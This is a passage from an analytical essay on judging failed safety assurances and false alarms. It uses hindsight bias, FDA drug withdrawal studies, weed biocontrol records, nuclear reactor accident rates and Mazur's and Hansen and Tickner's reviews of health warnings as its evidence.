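Vitali Sklyarov's estimate passes the same check more easily. It appeared in February 1986 in *Soviet Life*, a magazine the Soviet government published for American readers. It gave a number, named a harm and came from the minister responsible. Only its scope is unclear. If "one in 10,000 years" referred to the whole country, it implied a chance of about 1 in 60,000 of a meltdown in the next two months. If it referred to each of 50 reactors, the chance was about 1 in 1,200.

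Hindsight can mislead people about this entry too, but not by making them doubt the number, because the explosion really was evidence against it. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article on American law, argues that courts have not thought systematically about this use of outcomes as evidence of how likely they were beforehand. Suppose that before the accident someone was 90% sure that Sklyarov's figure was right for each reactor, and thought there was a 10% chance that the true risk was 100 times higher. A meltdown within two months should leave that person more than 90% confident in the higher risk. (The worldwide count of reactor accidents is a better guide to the actual rate.)

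The explosion alone can't show whether Sklyarov should have known that his figure was wrong. To judge that, a historian needs evidence from before April 1986, such as the 1983 citation from the two inspectors who called the reactor type dangerous.

### Warnings look clearer too

Hindsight also makes people who gave warnings look more perceptive. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied why the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 surprised the United States. She wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear", but beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". American officials had many signals, and only the attack made it obvious which ones mattered.

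In the Duluth experiment, one witness introduced an official memorandum on the hazards of the new bridge, which listed flooding alongside car accidents and boat collisions. After the flood, it would be easy to describe the memorandum as a warning to the city about flooding, just as it would have been easy to describe it as a warning about car accidents if a car had crashed through the barrier instead.

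Suppose that inspectors write severe reports about 30 of a country's 100 power stations, and two of those 30 later have serious accidents. The other 28 have none, so a severe report meant about a 7% chance of an accident. An investigator who opens only the files on the two stations will find an ignored warning in each, and may conclude that such reports reliably predict accidents. The reports were still worth acting on, since none of the other 70 stations had an accident. But the officials who received the two reports could not have known that their stations would be the ones to have accidents.

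The inspectors' prediction of a serious accident at Chernobyl was unusually specific because they named the reactor type as the reason. To know how much it should have worried officials in 1983, we would need to know how many other Soviet stations received similar citations. Vague warnings are even easier to misread. Someone who wrote in 1970 that a chemical "may have unforeseen effects" will seem to have predicted whatever the chemical turned out to do, so people who know the outcome can count a statement that predicted almost nothing as a correct alarm.

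Hindsight bias may make sceptics overconfident about their own judgement. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the 1975 paper, describes the bias as a form of overconfidence that could, in the extreme, make the past seem free of surprises while the future is full of them. A reader who thinks the danger was obvious in every case on a list of failed assurances will probably expect the next danger to be obvious too.

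### Quoting what people said at the time

The practical remedy is to admit only statements made before the event, with a date and a checkable source. The entry should quote the speaker's own words, including any qualification such as "practically" or "as far as it is possible". It should also record the harm the claim ruled out, the place and period it covered, and any stated probability. If the speaker left out any of these details, as Sklyarov did, the entry should note the gap instead of filling it with whichever reading makes the failure look worst.

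Warnings, like assurances, need to be judged by their exact words. If a compiler does this only for assurances and credits warnings with predicting everything that later happened, the comparison will favour the people who gave warnings. Deciding which dated statements to count is a separate question about the reference class.

A date does not remove all the hindsight, because the compiler still knows the outcome when deciding how confident a statement sounds. To avoid this, the compiler could copy Fischhoff's design by removing names and other clues from the statements, mixing them with assurances that held, and asking people who don't know the outcomes to rate how strong each claim is. This would work badly for the *Titanic*, which almost anyone would recognise, but well enough for an obscure solvent or food additive.

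Scientists use a similar remedy when they preregister a study, which lets them compare the result with what they wrote beforehand. But according to Rubin in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Hartmut Blank and colleagues complained in 2026 that people had taken for granted that researchers have hindsight bias about their own predictions and need this protection. A written record clearly keeps people from misremembering a prediction, though it is less certain that it makes them interpret the prediction fairly.

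Requiring a dated document will also exclude some assurances that really did fail, because companies and officials often give assurances in meetings, on the telephone or in leaflets that nobody keeps. A sceptic who accepts the rule will have a shorter list, but opponents will find it much harder to dispute.

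## How often do assurances fail when all of them are counted?

In a few fields, people record assurances before anyone knows whether they will hold. Drug regulators list the medicines they approve, biologists have catalogued the insects released to control weeds, and engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown at each nuclear plant. Researchers can start from these records, look up what happened next, and count the assurances that held as well as those that failed. This removes the main distortion in a list made only of disasters. But unnoticed failures still count as successes, and people can still disagree about how much harm makes an assurance a failure.

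### Medicines

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, it has decided that the benefits outweigh the known risks, which the label lists. Doctors and patients reasonably take the approval as an assurance that the drug has no undiscovered danger serious enough to change that decision.

In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) tracked the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 yearly editions of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a collection of official drug labels, for new boxed warnings, which are prominent notices about risks that may kill or seriously injure patients. By 2000, the FDA or the manufacturer had withdrawn 16 of the drugs (2.9%) for safety reasons, and 45 (8.2%) had acquired a new boxed warning. Five drugs were in both groups, so 56 (10.2%)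 had failed in at least one of these ways.

These percentages understate the risk, because some of the drugs were 25 years old and others were new. Suppose a regulator approved 100 drugs 25 years ago and 100 last year, and 20 of the old drugs and one of the new ones have since been withdrawn or given a new boxed warning. That is 10.5% of the 200, but a drug's risk over 25 years is closer to 20%. Lasser and colleagues corrected for this with the Kaplan-Meier method, which calculates the share of drugs still under observation that fail at each age and then combines those shares. They estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and a 4% chance of being withdrawn.

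Two drugs were withdrawn just too late to be counted. In a companion statement, Sidney Wolfe, one of the researchers, listed the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, withdrawn in August 2001 after 31 deaths, and the muscle relaxant rapacuronium, withdrawn in March 2001 after five. The FDA had approved both before 2000, and including them would raise the share of withdrawn drugs from 2.9% to 3.3%. But the FDA thought the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

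Lasser and others later extended the study to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. The Hospitalist reports that 4.3% had left the market for safety reasons and 15.2% had at least one boxed warning, and that half of the warnings came after the drug had been on sale for 12 years. A count made after a decade on sale would therefore have missed many of the failures.

Canada's figures are similar. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, 22 (4.2%) of the 528 new substances approved there between 1990 and 2009 later left the market. Nineteen (3.6% of those approved) left for safety reasons. Two others had harms that outweighed their benefits but posed no single specific danger, and the last was withdrawn because of vague concerns about its clinical trials.

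Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed the 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. Three (1.4%) were withdrawn, and KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* names them as the anti-inflammatory Bextra, the bowel drug Zelnorm and the psoriasis drug Raptiva. When Downing and colleagues also counted new boxed warnings and safety communications, which are the FDA's public notices about newly recognised risks, the total rose to 71 drugs (32%). The agency's defenders could therefore cite a failure rate of 1.4%, and its critics 32%, for the same drugs.

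The newest count, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), overlaps with this one. It followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024. Of these, 130 (23.2%) had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety communication. AJMC's news report on the study, *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, puts withdrawals alone at 1.4%.

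Doernberg and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after a 2007 law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs after approval. The FDA took action within five years on 20.7% of the drugs approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those approved afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs it acted on in that time, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. A regulator that looks harder will find more failures, and find them sooner, so a change in the rate can reflect the monitoring as much as the drugs. The same doubt applies to *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), which found 21.2 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs before a 1992 law to speed up approvals and 26.7 per 100 after it. The faster reviews may have let more dangerous drugs through, or doctors and the FDA may have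 become quicker to add warnings.

### What counts as a failed approval

The definition of failure can affect the failure rate more than the choice of drugs does. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* followed, for a median of 6.7 years, 214 orphan drugs (drugs for rare diseases) that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2018. The failure rate for these drugs varies greatly with the definition used.

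| If a failure is | Number of drugs | Share of the 214 |
|---|---|---|
| a permanent withdrawal for safety | 0 | 0% |
| a withdrawal or a temporary suspension | 1 | 0.5% |
| a first boxed warning after approval | 8 | 3.7% |
| a new or strengthened boxed warning, or a suspension | 31 | 14.5% |
| any safety-related change to the label | 148 | 69.2% |

Cancer drugs show a similar spread. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 drugs approved through a faster route that lets companies rely on early signs of benefit, such as tumour size. Two of them (3.8%) left the market for safety reasons, six (11.5%) got a new boxed warning, and 36 (69.2%) had some kind of safety action.

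Most label changes are not failed assurances. An approved drug comes with a list of known side effects, and adding another need not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve it. A rate of 69% therefore shows that regulators rarely know everything about a drug when they approve it, not that 69% of approvals were mistakes.

Withdrawal is a better sign of a failed assurance, but it misses some failures. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* criticises it as a measure because withdrawals are rare and depend partly on factors other than safety. One factor is whether patients have an alternative. The one suspended orphan drug, the cancer medicine ponatinib, went off the market in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It came back two months later because the benefits still seemed to outweigh the risk for the small group of patients who needed it. A new painkiller that caused clots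 as often would probably not have returned.

Some withdrawals are also hard to count as failed assurances. Lasser and colleagues mention cisapride, which the FDA approved for night-time heartburn in adults. Many paediatricians prescribed it to infants, and 24 infants reportedly died, but the approval did not cover infants. Alosetron, another bowel drug, left the market because it could cut off the blood supply to the bowel, a danger that had appeared in trials before approval. There the FDA seems to have misjudged a risk it knew about, which is in some ways a worse mistake than failing to discover one. A careful count would have to check what each approval covered, but the published studies count all withdrawals alike.

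### What the drug registers leave out

Counts of failed assurances miss harm that nobody reports. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors report fewer than 10% of adverse reactions to the FDA's voluntary system. The FDA can act on a drug after seeing only some of the cases, so this doesn't mean it misses 90% of dangerous drugs. If a drug seriously injures 500 people and doctors report one case in ten, the agency should get about 50 reports. At that rate, if a drug injures only five people, there is a 59% chance that it gets no reports. Rare harms are therefore likely to be missing from the count. Harms that look like ordinary illness, such as extra heart attacks among old people, are also likely to be missing.

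Firms can also stop selling a drug without anyone calling it a failure. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs removed from the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 and manufacturers discontinued the other 88. Some manufacturers may have had only commercial reasons, so the number of drugs counted as unsafe depends on how a researcher classifies those 88. The list includes only removed drugs, so it gives no failure rate by itself.

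A count of approved drugs misses failed assurances about drugs that were never approved. Thalidomide, for example, would not appear in a count of American approvals from its time, although its promoters' assurances failed. Suppose companies say that 100 drugs are safe. A regulator approves 80, two of which turn out to be dangerous, and rejects 20, eight of which would have been dangerous. The regulator's assurances failed 2.5% of the time, and the companies' would have failed 10% of the time. Studies of approved drugs measure the regulator's failure rate, but sceptics are often talking about the companies' rate.

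### Insects released against weeds

The cane toad is the standard cautionary example for biological control, the use of one species to suppress another. In 1935, Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations released toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles whose grubs were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned soon after the first release that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit.

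Nine years before the toads were released, scientists in Queensland released an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, to control the prickly pear cactus that had overrun huge areas of farmland. Its caterpillars destroyed most of the cactus within a few years. Few people outside Australia know this story, although the decision to release the moth was as much an assurance as the decision to release the toad.

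Biologists call a species that people release in this way an agent. They have kept good records of agents released against weeds. EPPO, the plant-protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises a world catalogue of 1,555 releases of 468 agents in 90 countries up to 2012. The catalogue only covers enemies of weeds, so the cane toad is not in it. Most of the agents in it are insects that eat a few kinds of plant, while a cane toad eats almost any small animal, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate a failure rate for toads.

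In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza (2014) counted 512 agents, with some additions of their own, and looked for reports that the agents had damaged plants other than the target weed. They graded the damage on a five-step scale. Minimal damage is occasional feeding, and minor damage is seasonal feeding from which the plants recover. Moderate damage reduces reproduction across a population, major damage visibly harms the population, and massive damage causes its rapid decline or the loss of a species.

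Most of the agents (91.6%) had no reported damage to other plants. Another 39 (7.6%) had done minimal or minor damage. Only four (0.8%) had done anything worse, all of it to cacti or thistles closely related to the target weed. One of these was the moth that had worked so well in Australia, which has no native cacti. People released it on Caribbean islands in the 1950s to control native cacti that they regarded as weeds, and it later turned up in Florida, where it threatens one of the rarest cacti in North America.

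Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, found more damage, probably largely because they also searched theses and unpublished reports and asked individual researchers. Of 457 agents released up to 2008, 60 (13.1%) had attacked plants other than their targets. Counting releases instead of agents gives a lower figure, 122 of 1,517 (8.0%), because people have released many agents in several countries or against several weeds.

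As with medicines, the rate depends on the definition. The 13.1% includes brief outbreaks in which hungry insects ate unrelated plants for a few days after finishing the weed. Hinz and colleagues call an attack sustained if the agent can live on the other plant permanently, and 18 agents (3.9%) had made sustained attacks. They thought two agents (0.4%), both thistle-feeding weevils, could reduce whole populations of native plants, and they discussed the cactus moth in Florida as a further case.

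### What host testing changed

Before releasing an agent, researchers now test which plants it will eat. Hinz and colleagues divide the history of this testing into three periods. Until 1960, researchers either did no tests or tested only whether the insect would eat crops. Between 1961 and 1990 they tested more of the weed's close relatives, but usually from the region the weed came from. From about 1990 they increasingly tested native plants from the region where they planned to release the agent.

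Testing close relatives first makes sense because insects that specialise on one plant are most likely to accept another with similar chemistry and structure. Consistent with this, 76% of the attacks were on plants in the same family as the weed. The thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*, now one of the worst cases, is an example of the gaps in older testing. In the 1960s researchers tested it on only one native American thistle of the main genus at risk, and checked only whether the adults would feed. Nobody required more, because ranchers wanted the weedy thistles gone and few people valued the native ones.

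The share of agents that attacked other plants fell from 18.2% in the first period to 9.9% in the last, and the share that did so permanently fell from 12% to 1%. The share of releases that led to an attack fell from 14.8% to 5.3%. Better tests are one explanation, and Hinz and colleagues add that countries may also have become stricter about which insects they let in. There has also been less time to detect attacks by recent agents, although the researchers left out releases after 2008 for this reason.

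Examining the failures individually strengthens the case for the tests. Hinz and colleagues split the attacks by the 60 agents into 132 cases. In 70 of them, the attack had been predicted, or could have been, from information available before the release. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant that the agent attacked. In the remaining four, researchers had tested the plant and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

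None of the four did lasting harm to valued plants, but they show how a test can mislead. In two cases, researchers had let the insect choose between the weed and another plant, and it preferred the weed. But in the field, a seed-eating insect may emerge when the weed has no seeds, which leaves it no choice. Hinz and colleagues recommend also testing insects with only one plant available. In a third case, the released moth came from a different population than the one researchers had tested.

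The four cases are the nearest thing in these records to a specific assurance that failed. They make up 0.3% of all releases, but the researchers do not say how many plants were tested and correctly cleared, so readers cannot calculate from this how often a negative test is wrong.

Kayri Havens and colleagues drew a less favourable conclusion from the same history in 2019, arguing that biological control has "demonstrable risks" and uncertain benefits, and should be "less frequent, better regulated, and better monitored". Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Havens and Colleagues (2019)*, replied that all of Havens's examples of damage came from early programmes that do not represent current practice. The fall in sustained attacks supports this reply, but only if people are noticing attacks by the newer agents.

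Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer write that surveys after a release are still rare and that many records come from chance observations. New Zealand probably monitors best, and eight of the 50 agents released there (16%) are known to have attacked other plants. But researchers have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50. If all eight attackers are among those 33, the rate is 24%. The same correction would raise the worldwide rate from 13.1% to about 20%, and the true correction could well be larger because most countries survey less. Hinz and colleagues still think that the most active countries would have noticed serious damage to rare plants.

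Suckling and Sforza mention that about 36% of the agents released in New Zealand never established themselves, and an insect that dies out can't attack anything for long. If the same share failed everywhere, about 330 of the 512 agents survived, and the share of survivors that did moderate or worse damage would be 1.2%, instead of 0.8% of all the agents released. The direct counts also leave out indirect effects. For example, flies introduced against knapweed may have fed deer mice and so increased their numbers.

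Finally, stricter testing keeps some useful agents from being released, so their safety is never recorded. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues looked at five agents that had worked well in the United States. Tests before release had either accurately predicted or overestimated the risk to other plants, yet the researchers concluded that regulators would probably reject all five today. The failure rate can therefore fall partly because regulators reject agents that would have been safe.

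### Nuclear reactors

Reactor engineers give their assurances as numbers. In a probabilistic safety assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and trace which safety systems would also have to fail for the reactor's core to be damaged. They estimate the probability of each failure and combine the estimates into a core damage frequency, the expected number of damaged cores per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

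For reactors cooled by ordinary water, the most common type, these assessments usually give between one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years and one in 100,000, according to Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. The estimate for a new design in Finland was one in 500,000. Licensing authorities accept such figures after reviewing them. (The higher end of the range matches the figure that *Soviet Life* printed before Chernobyl, if the minister meant each reactor.)

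After Fukushima, Sornette and colleagues counted three accidents that had damaged a reactor core in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The actual total in 2011 was close to the upper end of that range. A little over 400 reactors have run since then, bringing the total to roughly 21,000 reactor-years, with no further accident of this kind.

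Three accidents in 21,000 reactor-years is one per 7,000. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so five cores have melted altogether, or one per 4,200 reactor-years. Someone who lives beside a reactor should use the rate for cores, while someone estimating how often the world will have a nuclear disaster should use the rate for accidents. With 420 reactors, one accident per 7,000 reactor-years means one about every 17 years.

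A lower threshold gives a higher rate here too. Fuel also partly melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding these three accidents gives eight damaged cores, or about one per 2,600 reactor-years.

Another way to count is by reactor. The world has built around 650 power reactors, so if each came with an assurance that it would never melt down, five failures give a failure rate of 0.8%. That rate is easier to compare with the figures for drugs, although many of the reactors are still running and some may yet fail.

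### How much three accidents can show

Three accidents in 21,000 reactor-years are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If accidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives a 95% interval of one in 2,400 to one in 34,000 reactor-years, a 14-fold range. Counting the five melted cores instead would make the interval misleadingly narrow, because one tsunami caused three of the meltdowns, so they were not independent.

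The interval is still narrow enough to test the predictions. If the true rate were one in 10,000, we would expect about two accidents by now, with a 35% chance of three or more. If it were one in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 750. The record is therefore compatible with the most cautious safety studies but hard to reconcile with the most optimistic ones, at least when their estimates are applied to all the reactors that have run.

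An engineer could object that the predictions were for the usual kind of water-cooled reactor, and Chernobyl was a different design. If the usual kind accounts for four-fifths of all reactor-years, then at one in 100,000 the chance of both Three Mile Island and Fukushima would be about 1 in 80. That counts less against the predictions but is still unlikely.

A stronger objection is that reactors have improved. Sornette and colleagues report that the rate of nuclear incidents dropped by about 70% after Chernobyl. Roughly 17,000 of the 21,000 reactor-years have come since then, with one accident that damaged a core. Even if the true rate were one in 100,000 reactor-years, there would be a 16% chance of at least one such accident in that time. Counting only from Chernobyl onward makes the optimistic studies look much better, but it leaves out a disaster and uses a starting point chosen because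 of that disaster. The change in the rate of smaller incidents is better evidence of improvement, because there are more of them.

No test of this kind can check the figure for the new Finnish design, so people who believe it are relying on the engineers' model. If a type of reactor has had no accident in a given number of reactor-years, its true accident rate is probably below three divided by that number. To support a rate of one accident in 500,000 reactor-years, a design would have to run for about 1.5 million reactor-years without an accident, which would take today's world fleet more than 3,000 years.

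Sornette and colleagues describe several weaknesses of these models. The assessments usually treat a plant as a single reactor in isolation, so they neglect a flood or an earthquake that hits several reactors at once, as happened at Fukushima. They also exclude intentional failures, such as sabotage, and assume that the operators have a good safety culture. But specialists do not usually regard the results as the true risk, and use them mainly to compare designs and find weak points. A result produced for that purpose becomes an assurance only when a politician or a company presents it to the public as one.

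The comparison is worse for serious releases of radioactivity. Their predicted frequencies are typically ten times lower than those for core damage, or one in 100,000 reactor-years at the cautious end. At that rate, there was about a 2% chance of two or more such accidents in 21,000 reactor-years, yet Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts.

Because big accidents are so few, researchers have also studied smaller ones. Benjamin Sovacool used archives and press reports to compile 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. Sornette and colleagues compared these events with older safety studies and estimated that the studies had understated the frequency of events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. The comparison is rough, since the database included nuclear facilities other than power stations and the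 predictions were mostly based on work from the 1970s. Sornette and colleagues also found that although events became less frequent over time, the proportion that were very costly hardly changed. The industry seems to have got better at preventing accidents but not at containing them.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) later doubled the size of the data set. They estimated that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million had settled at about 0.003 per reactor-year, or just over one a year worldwide. They also estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, depending on the model.

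The count of power-reactor accidents also has gaps. It excludes accidents at military and research reactors, such as the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, in a reactor that made plutonium for weapons. The Soviet authorities kept quiet about an accident that damaged fuel at the Leningrad power station in 1975, and there may have been others like it. A complete meltdown with a large radioactive release would be very hard to hide, so the count probably includes every major accident at a power reactor but may miss smaller ones.

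### The rates side by side

The drug and weed-agent rates below are shares of everything approved or released. The reactor rates are per year of operation, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Register | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1975–1999 (Lasser and colleagues) | Withdrawal for safety by 2000 | 2.9% |
| The same drugs | Withdrawal or new boxed warning within 25 years | 20% (estimate) |
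| US drugs, 2001–2010 (Downing and colleagues) | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 32% |
| US drugs, 2001–2019 (Doernberg and colleagues) | Withdrawal for safety | 1.4% |
| US drugs for rare diseases, 1999–2018 | Any safety-related change to the label | 69.2% |
| Weed agents to 2008 (Hinz and colleagues) | Any recorded attack on another plant | 13.1% |
| The same agents | Sustained attack on another plant | 3.9% |
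| Weed agents to 2012 (Suckling and Sforza) | Harm to a whole population of another plant | 0.8% |
| Power reactors to 2026 | An accident that melted at least one core | 1 in 7,000 reactor-years |
| The same reactors | Each melted core in those accidents | 1 in 4,200 reactor-years |

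## How often do alarms about technology turn out to be false?

Unlike drug approvals, alarms about technology leave no complete record. Anyone can raise one in a newspaper article without registering it, and most readers soon forget it. Researchers who want to know how many alarms are false have mostly relied on collections that other people made for their own purposes, so their results depend heavily on which alarms those people included.

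### Thirty-one public controversies

In his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings that Americans heard between 1948 and 1971, including warnings about DDT, fluoridated water, the sweetener cyclamate, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. An article of the same title in *Resources* magazine reports that he judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 (42%) false.

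Mazur took his cases from Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), which described 45 episodes in which news about a technology had worried part of the public. He therefore couldn't fill his sample with alarms that suited a conclusion, although he did leave out some of Lawless's cases. According to the abstract of his research grant, on the database Grantome, he planned to re-evaluate more than 40. The final 31 are all warnings about health, which may explain the difference. Mazur wanted old cases because scientists had learned enough since 1977 to change the verdict on many of them.

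Mazur's *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (2001), an article from the same project, shows how he weighed the evidence. The US Public Health Service began a ten-year trial of fluoride in a few cities' drinking water in 1945, but in 1950 it recommended fluoridation nationwide without waiting for the trial to end. Opponents warned of cancer and other diseases. Mazur notes that a researcher can find a published report of almost any effect, so he relied mainly on a 1993 review of the stronger studies by a National Research Council expert panel.

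The panel found no credible evidence of a link between fluoridated water and cancer in more than 50 studies. The studies that opponents cited most had compared cities without adjusting properly for age, so fluoride appeared to raise cancer rates in cities with older residents. But the panel confirmed that fluoride discolours some people's teeth, and studies of hip fractures had conflicting results.

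The alarm about cancer was false and the alarm about stained teeth was correct, and the article gives no single verdict on fluoridation. It also calls the health officials of 1950 reckless for promoting the treatment on such thin evidence, so some people who raised a false alarm were reasonably worried. Even a verdict reached after 50 years may not be final. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that children exposed to fluoride at about twice the level recommended for American tap water tend to have lower IQs.

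Mazur's main aim was to find early signs that could help people judge a new warning. The best sign was the source, as warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. True warnings also tended to appear on their own, while false ones more often came when the news was already full of other health threats. The volume and tone of coverage did not help, because warnings hyped by journalists or sources were as likely to be true as those given routine treatment.

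According to the magazine article, Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) is an exception to Mazur's signs. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers had just been through a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. By those signs her warning should have been false, but DDT did harm a wide range of wildlife.

Thirty-one cases is also a small sample for finding patterns. Suppose that 12 of 15 warnings from scientists were true, against 6 of 16 from everyone else. A gap at least that large in the scientists' favour would arise by chance about one time in 50. That would be fairly strong evidence if Mazur had compared only the sources, but he compared several features, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. His signs would be more convincing if they also separated true alarms from false ones in cases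 he had not used to find them.

Lawless's choice of cases affects the 42%, but the net effect is hard to work out. His team chose 45 of more than 200 episodes, hoping they were representative but using no specific criteria. Every episode had to have reached the popular news and alarmed people. The team left out workplace dangers, many of which were real, and a warning that a company accepts at once may never become a controversy. Those omissions would make alarms look false more often than they are. But the sample also lacks false warnings that nobody took seriously, which has the opposite effect. A reviewer of Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* in the magazine *Choice* remarked that there was no comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true.

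Recording rates matter here as they do for failed assurances. Suppose people gave 1,000 warnings in those years, of which 200 were true and 800 false. If 9% of the true ones and about 1.6% of the false ones became famous controversies, the list would contain 18 true warnings and 13 false ones, as Mazur's does. If 900 were true and 100 false, recording rates of 2% and 13% would produce the same list, so the list is compatible with a false-alarm share of either 80% or 10%.

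Mazur's result about hype is weak evidence that reporters did not strongly prefer either true or false warnings, because the most heavily covered cases did not contain a larger share of either. It is therefore reasonable to start from roughly even odds that a new health warning is true if it has already become a public controversy, and to raise those odds if the warning came from ordinary research. The study can't support any figure for warnings that never became news.

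### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain of it. Critics often object that this leads to regulation of imaginary dangers. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested the objection by collecting the critics' own examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Of the 88 cases they collected, they accepted four as false alarms.

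Hansen and Tickner, two of the three researchers, explained the work at greater length in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. They define a regulatory false positive as a case in which an authority suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it, but later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They take that phrase from a climate science scale, on which it starts at 67%. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as measures, but a decision to do more research does not.

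For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at reviews by national agencies, and only then at individual studies. If the reviewers disagreed, they usually rejected the case.

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is the clearest of the four cases accepted as false alarms. In 1977 the United States required a warning label because saccharin gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later concluded that the process that causes these tumours in rats is not relevant to humans, and the government dropped the label.

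Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with radiation. American regulators approved it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew approval in 1968, after a review found problems such as fewer surviving offspring in animals that had eaten irradiated food. They gave no further approvals until the 1980s. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at normal doses is safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm only for consumers' health, because they found no similar evidence about workers' safety.

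The most expensive false alarm was over swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a new strain similar to the flu of 1918, which had killed at least 40 million people. Experts also believed that major epidemics came about every eleven years, which made one due, and that a new strain had never appeared without causing an epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and health officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated. The episode was arguably a failed assurance as well as a false alarm, since many of the scientists who advised Ford had thought that the vaccine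 was safe and there was little to lose.

The last case is Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected the blight to ruin another harvest, so it encouraged farmers to plant extra corn. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Two of the four warnings were about natural diseases, corn blight and swine flu. The blight had some connection with technology, because most American hybrid corn shared an inherited weakness to it, but swine flu had none. Only the warnings about saccharin and food irradiation were clearly false alarms about a technology.

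Hansen and Tickner sorted the other 84 cases into five groups. Adding up the full list in their chapter gives these numbers.

| Category | Cases | Why a case belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | A hazard exists, and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No authority acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
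| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The activity does some other harm | Second-hand smoke and breast cancer |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk creates another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case meets both conditions | Saccharin |

A critic and a regulator can describe the same decision differently. Nitrites, for example, prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, but can form chemicals that cause cancer. Critics called the fear of nitrites one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times. Regulators kept nitrites legal but lowered the permitted amount and required an ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner regard that as sensible management of a real risk.

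Lists of false alarms need checking as much as lists of failed assurances do. The "real risk" group includes the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, all of which had appeared in print as examples of needless fear.

### Why 4 out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found that four, about 5%, met their definition of a false positive. They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with cases in which governments ignored a warning. But the 5% is only the share of critics' complaints that met the definition. A false-alarm rate would require a count of all alarms, and this list includes a correct alarm only if a critic mistakenly called it false.

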